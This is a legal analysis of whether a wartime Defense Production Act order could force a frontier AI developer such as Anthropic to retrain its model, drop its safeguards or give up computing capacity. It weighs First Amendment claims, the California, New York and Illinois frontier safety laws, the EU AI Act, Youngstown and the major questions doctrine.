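The argument applies that reasoning to the way Anthropic trains Claude:

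1. Anthropic's staff write a long document, which the company calls a constitution, that sets out the values Claude should have.
2. They train the model on it, and make many judgments along the way, such as whether it refuses too often or too rarely.
3. The finished weights carry those values, much as a website's code carries its designer's message.
4. An order to train a model with opposite values would therefore force the company to create an expressive work that it disagrees with.

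This version of the argument has the advantage that a court need not decide whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's own speech. An argument based on the answers is weakest for military use, because Anthropic can hardly claim to be the speaker if the Pentagon runs the model on its own systems. Özden points out that under an argument based on the answers, the government could arguably use the Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights.

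Özden assumes that the Pentagon could have got what it wanted only if Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution, but the California record suggests that the negotiations were about contract terms. Signing a contract that permits more uses does not require anyone to create an expressive work. So even if a court accepts Özden's argument, it protects a developer against forced retraining but probably not against losing its usage terms.

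The government would also dispute that training is expression. Colorado had agreed that the designer's websites were expressive, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide what counts as expression. Officials could say that a targeting model on a classified network has no audience for its maker's views, and that its refusals are a product feature, like a car's speed limiter. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

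The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives some support to the government's view. The court rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim and treated Claude's restrictions as a question of whether the software would work when the Pentagon needed it. But the case concerned the government's freedom not to buy a product. An order to make one is much more intrusive, and the court had no reason to consider it.

### Whether the same objections apply to orders that add safeguards

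A broad reading of the Act would help presidents with opposite aims. If a court held that "development" services include retraining Claude to help choose targets, a later president could cite the decision to make a developer train its model to refuse help with biological weapons. If usage terms are not part of the product, officials could add them as well as remove them, for example by giving a developer scarce chips only if it forbids its customers certain uses. If a developer defeated the Pentagon by proving that the Act does not cover new products, its competitors could use the same defense against safety orders.

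The new-product objection depends on what the developer already sells, not on whether the order would add or remove safeguards. If the Pentagon ordered a copy of Claude with the commercial version's filters, it would be ordering safeguards that Anthropic already supplies. Anthropic could reject an order for a filter that nobody had yet built, or for a model without safeguards, on the ground that it does not supply that item.

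The purpose of the order matters more. Strengthening or weakening the safeguards on a model for the armed forces is clearly a matter of national defense. A priority order could specify either change, but only for the copy the government was buying. To add safeguards to the public version, officials would need an allocation order, a shortage to justify it, and an explanation of how the safeguards served national defense. They also could not hire another contractor to do the work, as they might for their own copy, because the developer runs the public version on its own machines. In these respects, the Act makes it easier to weaken the safeguards on a military model than to strengthen those on a civilian one.

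The First Amendment may favour safeguards. Özden accepts that the argument from *303 Creative* would also protect developers against safety rules. If a law dictated a model's values, courts would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the government could often avoid that test by regulating what a system does and letting the company choose how to comply. Özden's example is a law against civilian robots killing people. A manufacturer could comply by retraining the robot, adding a software filter or fitting a mechanical lock.

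An order to add safeguards to a language model could work the same way. It might require the developer to keep users from getting working instructions for a pathogen, but let it choose between training and a filter. An order to remove safeguards is harder to write this way. If the model was trained to refuse, the developer has to retrain it, because a filter can only block answers. The pathogen order could still face a free-speech objection from the developer or its users, because it regulates the content of the answers users may receive.

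If a court did apply strict scrutiny, an order to remove safeguards might also be harder to defend than an order to add them. In February Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, which would make it hard to prove that the government needed to force Anthropic to retrain its model. That argument would not work against an order to add safeguards, because no other supplier can remove the danger from a model that is already helping the public to make weapons. The government's case for removing safeguards would improve in a war if one developer's model was far ahead of the rest. Axios reported in February that Claude was the only model in the military's most sensitive systems, and a defense official said the Pentagon needed it "now".

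The Supreme Court did not say that it was applying strict scrutiny in *303 Creative*. Özden thinks the test still applies, but acknowledges that the opinion reads more like a flat ban on compelled expression. If it is a flat ban, and training counts as expression, then no emergency could justify ordering a developer to change its model's values. That would protect Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons, and also a developer that refused to train its model not to help with biological weapons.

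A president could avoid most of this by requiring safety measures rather than particular values. Özden expects courts to be lenient towards requirements to publish safety plans, report incidents and follow safety protocols, because these do not specify what a model should believe or refuse. That may be a little optimistic, since courts sometimes treat compelled disclosure as compelled speech. But a developer would have much less to object to in an order to test a model and protect its weights than in an order that listed what the model must refuse.

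## Which safety duties would a wartime order displace?

Congress still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The binding safety duties on an American frontier developer come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. They mostly require a developer to write a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A company can usually do this while filling a military order. It would struggle if the order left too little time for the tests in its plan, removed a safeguard the plan promises, or required secrecy.

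### Three state laws on one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

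*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", in effect a safety plan. The plan must describe how the company looks for and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside testers and protects its model weights. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without real human supervision; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

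When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also report critical safety incidents, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and protect employees who raise safety concerns.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same template as California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for state regulation. The New York and Illinois texts (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) differ from California's on several points that matter in a war.

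| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
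| Yields to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |

In all three states, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of these laws sets how long a developer must test a model or what score it must reach, and none lets state officials block a release because of bad results. New York came closest when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that version would have required developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law does not include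 that requirement. New York and Illinois will bar large developers from operating frontier models there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

The Illinois audit doesn't delay releases either. An independent auditor will check once a year whether the company has followed the law. So no current state law requires anything like the 90-day audit before delivery that was used earlier to illustrate a conflict with a Pentagon deadline.

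A company's own safety policy is not law, but the state laws make one part of it enforceable. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its published plan, though it can rewrite that plan. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards the freedom to rewrite the plan as a central weakness of SB 53. Promises made outside the plan bind a company even less, although California prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

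The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Officials who wanted a model quickly could therefore ignore the accord without having to argue that a wartime order preempts it.

### What the states already leave to the armed forces

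All three states exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A developer's plan therefore does not have to cover damage that American forces might lawfully do with a model, for example by shutting down a Chinese port.

The exclusion does not cover every reportable incident, because some are defined without reference to catastrophic risk. A developer would still have to report the theft of a military model's weights by Chinese agents if someone died as a result, or a loss of control that injured someone. But developers can report only the incidents they discover, and Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov.

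California makes a much larger concession. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A Pentagon priority order that the developer has accepted should count as such a contract. If so, California's own law would remove the conflicting duty, and nobody would need to settle whether the Defense Production Act preempts it.

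The word "strictly" suggests that the developer must show it could not both perform the contract and comply with SB 53, not just that doing both would be inconvenient. The clause also covers only contracts with the federal government. It would not cover a rated order from a weapons maker with its own rated contract, because the developer's contract would be with the weapons maker. Nor would it cover an allocation order, which is not a contract. In either case the developer would have to argue preemption, which also limits SB 53's reach under its own terms.

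The contract clause also applies in peacetime. The Pentagon and a willing developer could agree today on a delivery date or secrecy term that is incompatible with one of SB 53's duties. The clause is therefore a more practical threat to California's rules than the Act, because it requires neither an emergency nor a reluctant company.

New York and Illinois have no similar contract clause. New York's exceptions, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), cover academic research at universities, the Empire AI research consortium and a related institute. A Pentagon contract could therefore excuse a developer subject to all three laws in California but not in New York or Illinois, unless federal law preempted those two states' laws.

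All three states let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe what it removed, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Where an order and a duty would collide

The table uses the strictest state version of each duty. "Impossible" means the developer cannot obey both the duty and the order, "slower" means it can obey both but one of them takes longer, and "no problem" means the duty and the order hardly affect each other.

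| Duty | Priority order | Allocation order | Order for an altered model | Order that also demands secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | No problem | No problem | Slower, if the plan needs rewriting | No problem, since the developer can redact it |
| Assessing a model before release | Slower; impossible if the deadline is shorter than the promised tests | Slower | Slower; impossible if the order removes a safeguard that the plan promises | Slower, if outside testers need security clearance |
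| Reporting incidents | No problem | No problem | No problem | Impossible for secret details |
| Audits (Illinois, from 2028) | No problem | No problem | No problem | Slower; impossible if the order bars all outsiders |
| Protecting whistleblowers | No problem | No problem | No problem | Impossible for secret disclosures to state officials; no problem for properly handled disclosures to federal ones |

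Most of the duties marked "no problem", such as reports, audits and whistleblower channels, take some staff time but almost no computing capacity. An incident report, for example, needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. A developer therefore cannot plausibly blame an order for computing capacity when it neglects these duties.

An allocation order could severely slow testing, but it would not normally force the developer to release anything. A company that lost half its accelerators could hold back its next public model until it had finished the tests. Commercial pressure might push it to release sooner, especially if a rival had lost less capacity, but that would not be a legal conflict. A directive that reserved every machine for defense work could create one.

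An order for an altered model may conflict with what the developer has promised in its plan. Suppose the company has committed to training every model to refuse help with biological weapons, and the armed forces order a version without that refusal to study such attacks. Assuming the order is lawful, the company cannot both fill it and keep to its plan. The company also has to publish a new transparency report if it delivers a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, though it could redact much of the report.

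Officials might avoid these state duties by ordering a copy of the weights and paying another contractor to retrain the model. The state laws define a frontier developer by the computing power it uses for training, and retraining takes far less than the original run, so the contractor would probably fall below the threshold. The text is not entirely clear, though, because the computing power that makes a model a frontier model includes both its original training and later modifications. If the government retrained the model itself, it would not be a frontier developer under the New York and Illinois laws, which cover only nongovernmental persons.

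Secrecy causes the most conflicts. The statutes let a developer redact the documents it publishes, but they give no such right for the incident reports it sends to state officials. Those reports are exempt from public records laws, but that would not make it lawful to send classified information to an official who lacks clearance. The developer could report that an incident occurred and leave out the classified details. If the incident's existence was itself classified, the developer could not report it at all. In California, the contract clause might then excuse the failure to report, provided the developer's contract contained the secrecy requirement.

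Whistleblowers would keep part of their protection. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee could not lawfully give classified information to the attorney general but could still give it to a federal official with the right clearance. This safeguard is weaker if the official works for the department that wants the model.

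To protect secrets, Illinois's audit rules let a developer require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. For a military model, the auditor would presumably also need a security clearance. It would have to understand frontier AI and have no financial interest in the developer, and few firms are likely to meet all three conditions.

The states' laws also allow for a federal reporting system that could remove much of the conflict. California and New York may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, and Illinois must. A developer that followed the designated rules would count as complying with the state's. In a war, it could then send classified reports to cleared federal staff. But New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois will accept only a federal system that includes independent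 audits.

Congress has not created such a system. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text of that proposal. The bill will expire unless it passes before this Congress ends in January.

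President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement as the main attempts, none of which is a statute. An order under the Defense Production Act would rest on a statute, so states would have more reason to take it seriously, even if they have little to fear from the earlier measures.

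### An invented case: ten days to deliver, thirty days of tests

In a hypothetical war with China that begins in spring 2027, the government places a priority order on day 20 for a frontier developer's newest model and requires delivery by day 30. The developer's published plan promises 30 days of testing before any deployment. If testing starts at once, it will end on day 50, 20 days after the delivery date.

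The developer chose the 30-day figure and wrote it into its own plan, which California and New York require it to follow. Illinois will not require a plan until 2028. Giving the model to the Pentagon counts as deployment because these laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party and do not exempt the government.

The conflict may be smaller than 20 days. Suppose the developer with 100,000 accelerators, 5,000 of them for safety testing, plans to test in two stages. Automated tests take 18 days on the 5,000 machines, or 18 × 5,000 = 90,000 accelerator-days. Human experts then need 12 days, which extra machines cannot shorten. If the company moves 10,000 machines from training to testing, the automated tests take 90,000 ÷ 15,000 = 6 days, assuming the work divides evenly. The experts would then finish on day 38.

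The order therefore displaces at most eight days of testing, and only if the developer borrows machines from its training work. Otherwise, the experts will not have begun by day 30. A judge who read "strictly conflicts" literally might ask why the company had not moved the machines.

For the eight days that do not fit, the developer could rely on SB 53's contract clause in California. In New York, it would need to persuade a court that federal law preempts the duty. One district judge has accepted that argument in an oil pipeline case, but no appeals court has yet confirmed it for an order like this. The developer would risk a penalty in New York of up to $1 million for a first violation, though section 707 might protect it from that.

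The company may not need either argument. On day 20 it could amend its plan to allow faster military deliveries in wartime, and it would have until day 50 to publish the change and its reasons. Having this option would undermine any claim that state law had blocked the faster deliveries. Before publishing the change, the company still could not tell the public that it was giving every model 30 days of tests.

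The Pentagon could help by accepting the model for evaluation on day 30. Under the state laws, a developer does not "deploy" a model by providing it mainly for development or evaluation. Military staff could run their own trials while the company's experts finished, and the armed forces could start using the model on day 38. This arrangement would satisfy both the order and the plan if commanders could wait eight days and the order did not demand a model ready for operations.

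If they could not wait, the developer would still have most of its other duties. It would have to produce a transparency report by day 30. It could redact the report where necessary, but could not claim in it to have completed tests it had skipped. It would also have to report any critical safety incident it discovered, within 72 hours under New York law. The experts could go on testing the model after delivery and warn the Pentagon about what they found, though the state laws do not require the Pentagon to act on their warnings.

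The order leaves in place all 30 days of planned tests for the civilian version, though the developer could finish them in 18 days if it keeps using the extra machines for them. If it launched that version on day 30 anyway to get ahead of a competitor, it would break its plan, and state attorneys general could seek penalties because the order covers only the military's copy.

But the company could also amend its plan for the public version. It would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, and customers or journalists might object, but no state official could stop the release. In this case, civilian testing depends much more on the company's managers than on the Pentagon. A wartime order could still influence those managers, because after delivering one model in 10 days, they may find it harder to defend taking 30 days on the next.

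### Why European duties stay in force

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines as making it available there for the first time. An American developer with European customers is therefore subject to it. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, according to the European Commission's service desk. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

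Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, one reason is that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The exclusion refers to AI "systems" and does not mention general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether a developer could rely on it for a model itself.

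A wartime order would seldom have to displace duties under the EU AI Act. A version of a model supplied only to the Pentagon and run on American machines never reaches the EU market, and the Act does not apply to it. A model that serves both soldiers and civilians is a harder case. The later part of Recital 24, which DATUREX (2024) reprints, allows armed forces to use a system that also has civilian purposes without bringing their use under the Act. But the provider must still comply for the civilian product, so selling a model to the Pentagon would not exempt a developer's European chatbot that uses the same model.

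Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog also warn that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. A model that helps a European power company repel Chinese hackers might serve both.

An order under the Defense Production Act cannot displace duties under EU law. The Supremacy Clause has no effect in Europe, and a European regulator does not have to accept a defense under section 707. The EU's rules also do not exempt civilian products because another country is at war. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

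Most orders would not conflict with a developer's safety duties, but one that demanded secrecy could. Suppose a flaw in a military model has also caused a serious incident in the European version, and American officials classify everything about the flaw. The developer would have to either withhold information from the European regulator or break its secrecy obligations at home. An emergency order that restricted technical exchanges with foreigners could create a similar conflict.

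A developer can reduce this danger before it receives an order. It could keep the military version separate from the European one, with different weights and different staff, so that it would learn less about one from an incident in the other. It could also ask American officials to exempt confidential reports to foreign regulators from the order. Officials might agree if the alternative was to leave a dangerous model running in allied countries.

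If the order has arrived and contains no exception, the company could ask the European regulator to accept a partial report or allow more time. It could also postpone a new European release until it has finished its evaluations. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that research and development before a model's release are outside the EU AI Act, so the company could keep working on the model while it waited.

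As a last resort, the developer could withdraw the model from Europe. That would end most of its future duties there, but the developer would still have to report incidents that had already happened, and its European customers would lose the service during a war. Some of those customers might supply US allies, which would give the US government a reason to negotiate with the EU before the developer had to withdraw.

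## Would courts restrain a president in wartime?

A developer that thought an order unlawful could ask a federal court to block it. The Supreme Court stopped a president from taking over an industry during the Korean War, but that president had not relied on a statute. An order under the Defense Production Act would rest on one, so a developer would have to show that the order goes further than the Act allows. The developer would also need a quick ruling, because winning after handing over a retrained model would do it little good.

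### How Truman lost the steel mills

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts. President Truman referred the dispute to the Federal Wage Stabilization Board, but the board's report did not settle it, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (opinions on FindLaw). Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action.

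Truman had passed over several statutes, and his lawyers relied instead on his "inherent power" under the Constitution. The Selective Service Act let him seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory government order. Title II of the Defense Production Act, then still in force, let him take property, but his lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a labor law, allowed inquiries and sometimes injunctions to delay a strike. While drafting that law, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures.

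The Court ruled 6–3 against him on 2 June, according to the civics site Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. He wrote that commanders might have broad powers in a theater of war, but that keeping factories open during a labor dispute was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

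Justice Robert Jackson agreed, and in a separate opinion he sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

- **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest.
- **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** The president has only his own constitutional powers, in a "zone of twilight" where events may matter more than legal theory.
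- **The action goes against what Congress has expressed or implied.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts should examine his claim with caution.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which had already passed laws on when the government could seize property. He also rejected the argument that Truman had gained power over the mills by sending troops to Korea, because a president could then expand his control at home by starting a fight abroad. That objection would also apply to an undeclared war over Taiwan. But Justice Harold Burton, also in the majority, noted that the country had not faced "an imminent invasion or threatened attack". A president might cite that remark if China had just struck Guam.

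### Why an order under the Act is harder to attack

A rated order for a developer's existing model would have the congressional authorization that Truman lacked in *Youngstown*. Jackson wrote that even a seizure under an act of Congress would have "the strongest of presumptions and the widest latitude of judicial interpretation" behind it. The challenger would carry a heavy burden, and a developer that cited *Youngstown* against such an order would probably lose.

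The president would lose that advantage if the order did not fit the Act. For example, the Act requires him to make two findings before he controls how a material is distributed in the civilian market. If he rationed accelerators without those findings, he would be acting against Congress's expressed will. Taking a developer's weights without buying them would raise a similar problem, since Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse and attached conditions to the seizure laws that remain. A president who ignored those conditions because meeting them took too long would repeat Truman's mistake.

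The president would also have a weaker case if the Defense Production Act had lapsed. He could argue that the war made the order necessary anyway, but Congress would have let that power expire while leaving him others, such as section 18 of the Selective Service Act.

Most disputes over AI would be less clear than these. Congress has plainly authorized the president to compel some contracts, but the parties would disagree about whether that authority covers a particular demand, such as retraining a model.

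### What the tariff ruling did to the major questions doctrine

The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for vast powers, could apply to some of these disputes. The Supreme Court has used this reasoning to rule against the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans, and a plan to move the country away from coal power.

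The doctrine came up again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA, the emergency law on foreign dealings, to impose tariffs that at one point reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the statute does not authorize tariffs.

Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, reasoned that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's 50 years, that the economic stakes were enormous, and that Congress normally sets strict limits when it lets a president impose tariffs. He refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. The Regulatory Review's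 *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) therefore calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the ruling, even though the president lost.

The government could also use part of the ruling to defend orders under the Defense Production Act. The majority contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary", and called that wording "sweeping" and "discretion-conferring". Title I of the Act has very similar wording. Four dissenting judges in a lower court had described IEEPA as an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*. That description suits the Defense Production Act better, since Congress has repeatedly renewed it after seeing how presidents use it.

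A war would also help the government in court. Roberts stressed that tariffs are a form of taxation, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, and that the government had not defended them as a use of the president's war powers. The Court did not address what powers the president might have in wartime. The three dissenters would have relaxed the doctrine for foreign affairs, so they might be even more willing to relax it for military supply.

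### Applying the doctrine to two AI orders

If the president ordered one developer to supply a model without safeguards, the developer could invoke the major questions doctrine. It could argue that Congress would not have left the use of autonomous weapons to a law about production, and that no president has used the Act to make a company remove a safety feature. But an order for one model is far smaller than the programs the Court has struck down, and the government would describe it as a military purchase. Rozenshtein's argument that courts would become more sceptical as an order moved away from existing products would still apply. Because the order would cover only one company, though, a judge might decide the case on the ordinary meaning of "services" and "conditions" without reaching the doctrine.

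If the president used the allocation power to forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a federal license, the case would look much more like those the government has lost. The order would regulate a whole industry, the Act does not mention licenses, and no president has used it to create a licensing scheme. Congress has also considered AI legislation without passing a comprehensive law. The developer could argue that the president was using a power over the distribution of scarce goods to impose a policy that Congress had not adopted.

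The doctrine therefore threatens an industry-wide safety rule more than an order that strips safeguards from one military model. A president who wanted safety rules could reduce the risk by asking for less, for example by placing temporary safety conditions on allotments of scarce accelerators. The government could cite the rationing of metals in the Korean War as a precedent. A president who ordered every developer to remove its safeguards would increase the risk, because a wider order would look more like a major policy.

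The votes are hard to predict. In the tariff case, Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan and her colleagues had previously read broad statutes generously, including some written for emergencies. They might read the Defense Production Act the same way and uphold a licensing scheme, or they might find that "allocate" does not include licensing, just as "regulate" does not include taxing.

### Why judges would hesitate

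Anthropic's case in Washington shows how national security can affect a ruling before a court has decided who is right. On 8 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while the case continued, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). *US court refuses to stay Pentagon's 'supply-chain risk' blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but called it "primarily financial in nature", as Index.vn's *Federal appeals court in Washington DC denies Anthropic request* reports.

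A court would probably give even more weight to the military's needs if American ships were under fire. A developer could answer that being forced to build something is a more serious harm than losing a customer. But a judge who feared that an injunction might lead to deaths would want to see a very clear legal error before granting one.

The government might also support its order with secret evidence, such as intelligence about a Chinese model. A judge can read classified material privately, but the developer's lawyers might not see all of it and could not rebut what they had not seen. The secrecy would matter less in a dispute about what the Act means, or about how the developer's model works, which the developer knows better than the Pentagon does.

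Title I lets the president act as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate". Rozenshtein quotes Baker describing this as the sort of language that executive-branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Under this wording, the question is whether the president thought an action necessary or appropriate, and a court has little basis for finding that he did not. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that similar wording in a law on CIA dismissals ruled out ordinary review of the director's judgment, but not review of constitutional claims.

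Still, courts do not always accept a security justification. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin blocked the government's other measures against Anthropic, and the court called the government's record justifying them "slim". Officials who issued a hurried order against a company they had publicly attacked could also struggle to justify it in court.

### What section 709 exempts

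The Defense Production Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, does not exempt orders from judicial review. Section 709, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts regulations under the Defense Production Act from sections 551 to 559 of Title 5, which cover matters such as rulemaking and hearings. It does not mention the sections on judicial review, which begin at 701.

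Section 709 also restores some of the procedural requirements it removes. Officials must normally publish a regulation and allow at least 30 days for public comment. They can skip this if they find that urgent and compelling circumstances make it impracticable, but the regulation must then be temporary, and they must take comments before making it final. A war would easily qualify as urgent. An order to a single company may not count as a regulation, in which case there would be no comment period.

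Until 1992, section 709 of the Defense Production Act excluded almost everything done under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress then narrowed the exclusion, which makes it harder for the government to argue that courts have no role. A developer could ask a judge to set aside a Commerce Department order as arbitrary or beyond the department's authority. Challenging a finding by the president himself would be harder, because he is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act.

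### Obey first, sue afterwards

A developer that ignored an order would risk prosecution if its lawyers were wrong, because wilful disobedience is a crime. Under section 706, once officials show that a company is violating the Act or is about to, the court "shall" grant an order without requiring the government to post a bond. Ignoring that court order could bring penalties for contempt. Section 706 also allows prosecutions for earlier violations to continue after the Act lapses, so waiting for it to expire would not help.

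Obeying is much safer, because section 707 shields a company that complies from liability even if a court later strikes down the order. Bullock therefore told Rozenshtein that a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The steel companies did much the same in 1952 and got their mills back, but a developer that handed over its weights could never be sure it had recovered every copy.

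A supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order, which leaves some time to sue before delivery. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in California 17 days after filing suit, although the injunction took effect only on 2 April, a week later, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On that schedule, a developer could have a ruling before it had to accept an ordinary order. It would have much less chance of getting one in time if the government gave it hours to respond to an emergency preparedness order.

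### When the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This would make an order more expensive but would not prevent a lawful taking.

A priority order would rarely raise a takings issue, because the government buys the product at the developer's normal price. The developer's claim would be stronger if the Pentagon used its machines or took a copy of its weights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, and a developer could argue that much of the weights' value comes from nobody else having them.

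An order that only forbids a use is much less likely to lead to payment. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free workers for more urgent war production. The owners sought compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the mines, because it had neither occupied nor used them.

Compensation could depend on whether the government uses a developer's machines or only restricts their use. Suppose a directive affects 30,000 accelerators for 182 days, and a fair rent is $2 an hour for each. The rent would come to 30,000 × $2 × 24 × 182, or about $262 million, if the government used the machines, but it might owe nothing if it only forbade the developer to train a commercial model on them. Customers who lost access would also struggle to recover their losses from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United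 States* (1923), the Court denied compensation to a company whose contract to buy steel plate became worthless when the government claimed the mill's output.

Compensation is least certain when the order was unlawful. Truman's lawyers argued in 1952 that the steel companies did not need an injunction, since they could recover their losses later if they won. The Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover losses when officials had taken their property without authority. A developer could use this point to persuade a judge to act early, particularly a judge inclined to treat its losses as only financial.

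### Threats that never become orders

The government may get what it wants without issuing an order. Baker wrote that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. This leverage can be used cooperatively. In the preamble on the website of CSET, the Georgetown research center that published his report, he praises the Biden administration's "friendly" use of the Act during the pandemic, when officials worked out with industry what they needed.

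Rozenshtein applies Baker's point to Hegseth's threat against Anthropic. He argues that Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour, not a win in court, so the legal uncertainty may have helped him. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, so Anthropic was on its own.

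A company can rationally give in even if it expects to win in court. Suppose accepting the government's terms would cost a developer $500 million, while resisting would cost it $2 billion in government and contractor business over six months, none of which it could recover. Even if it were certain to win, it would save $1.5 billion by settling. It would need another reason to fight, such as a belief that the government's intended use was dangerous or a fear that its researchers would leave.

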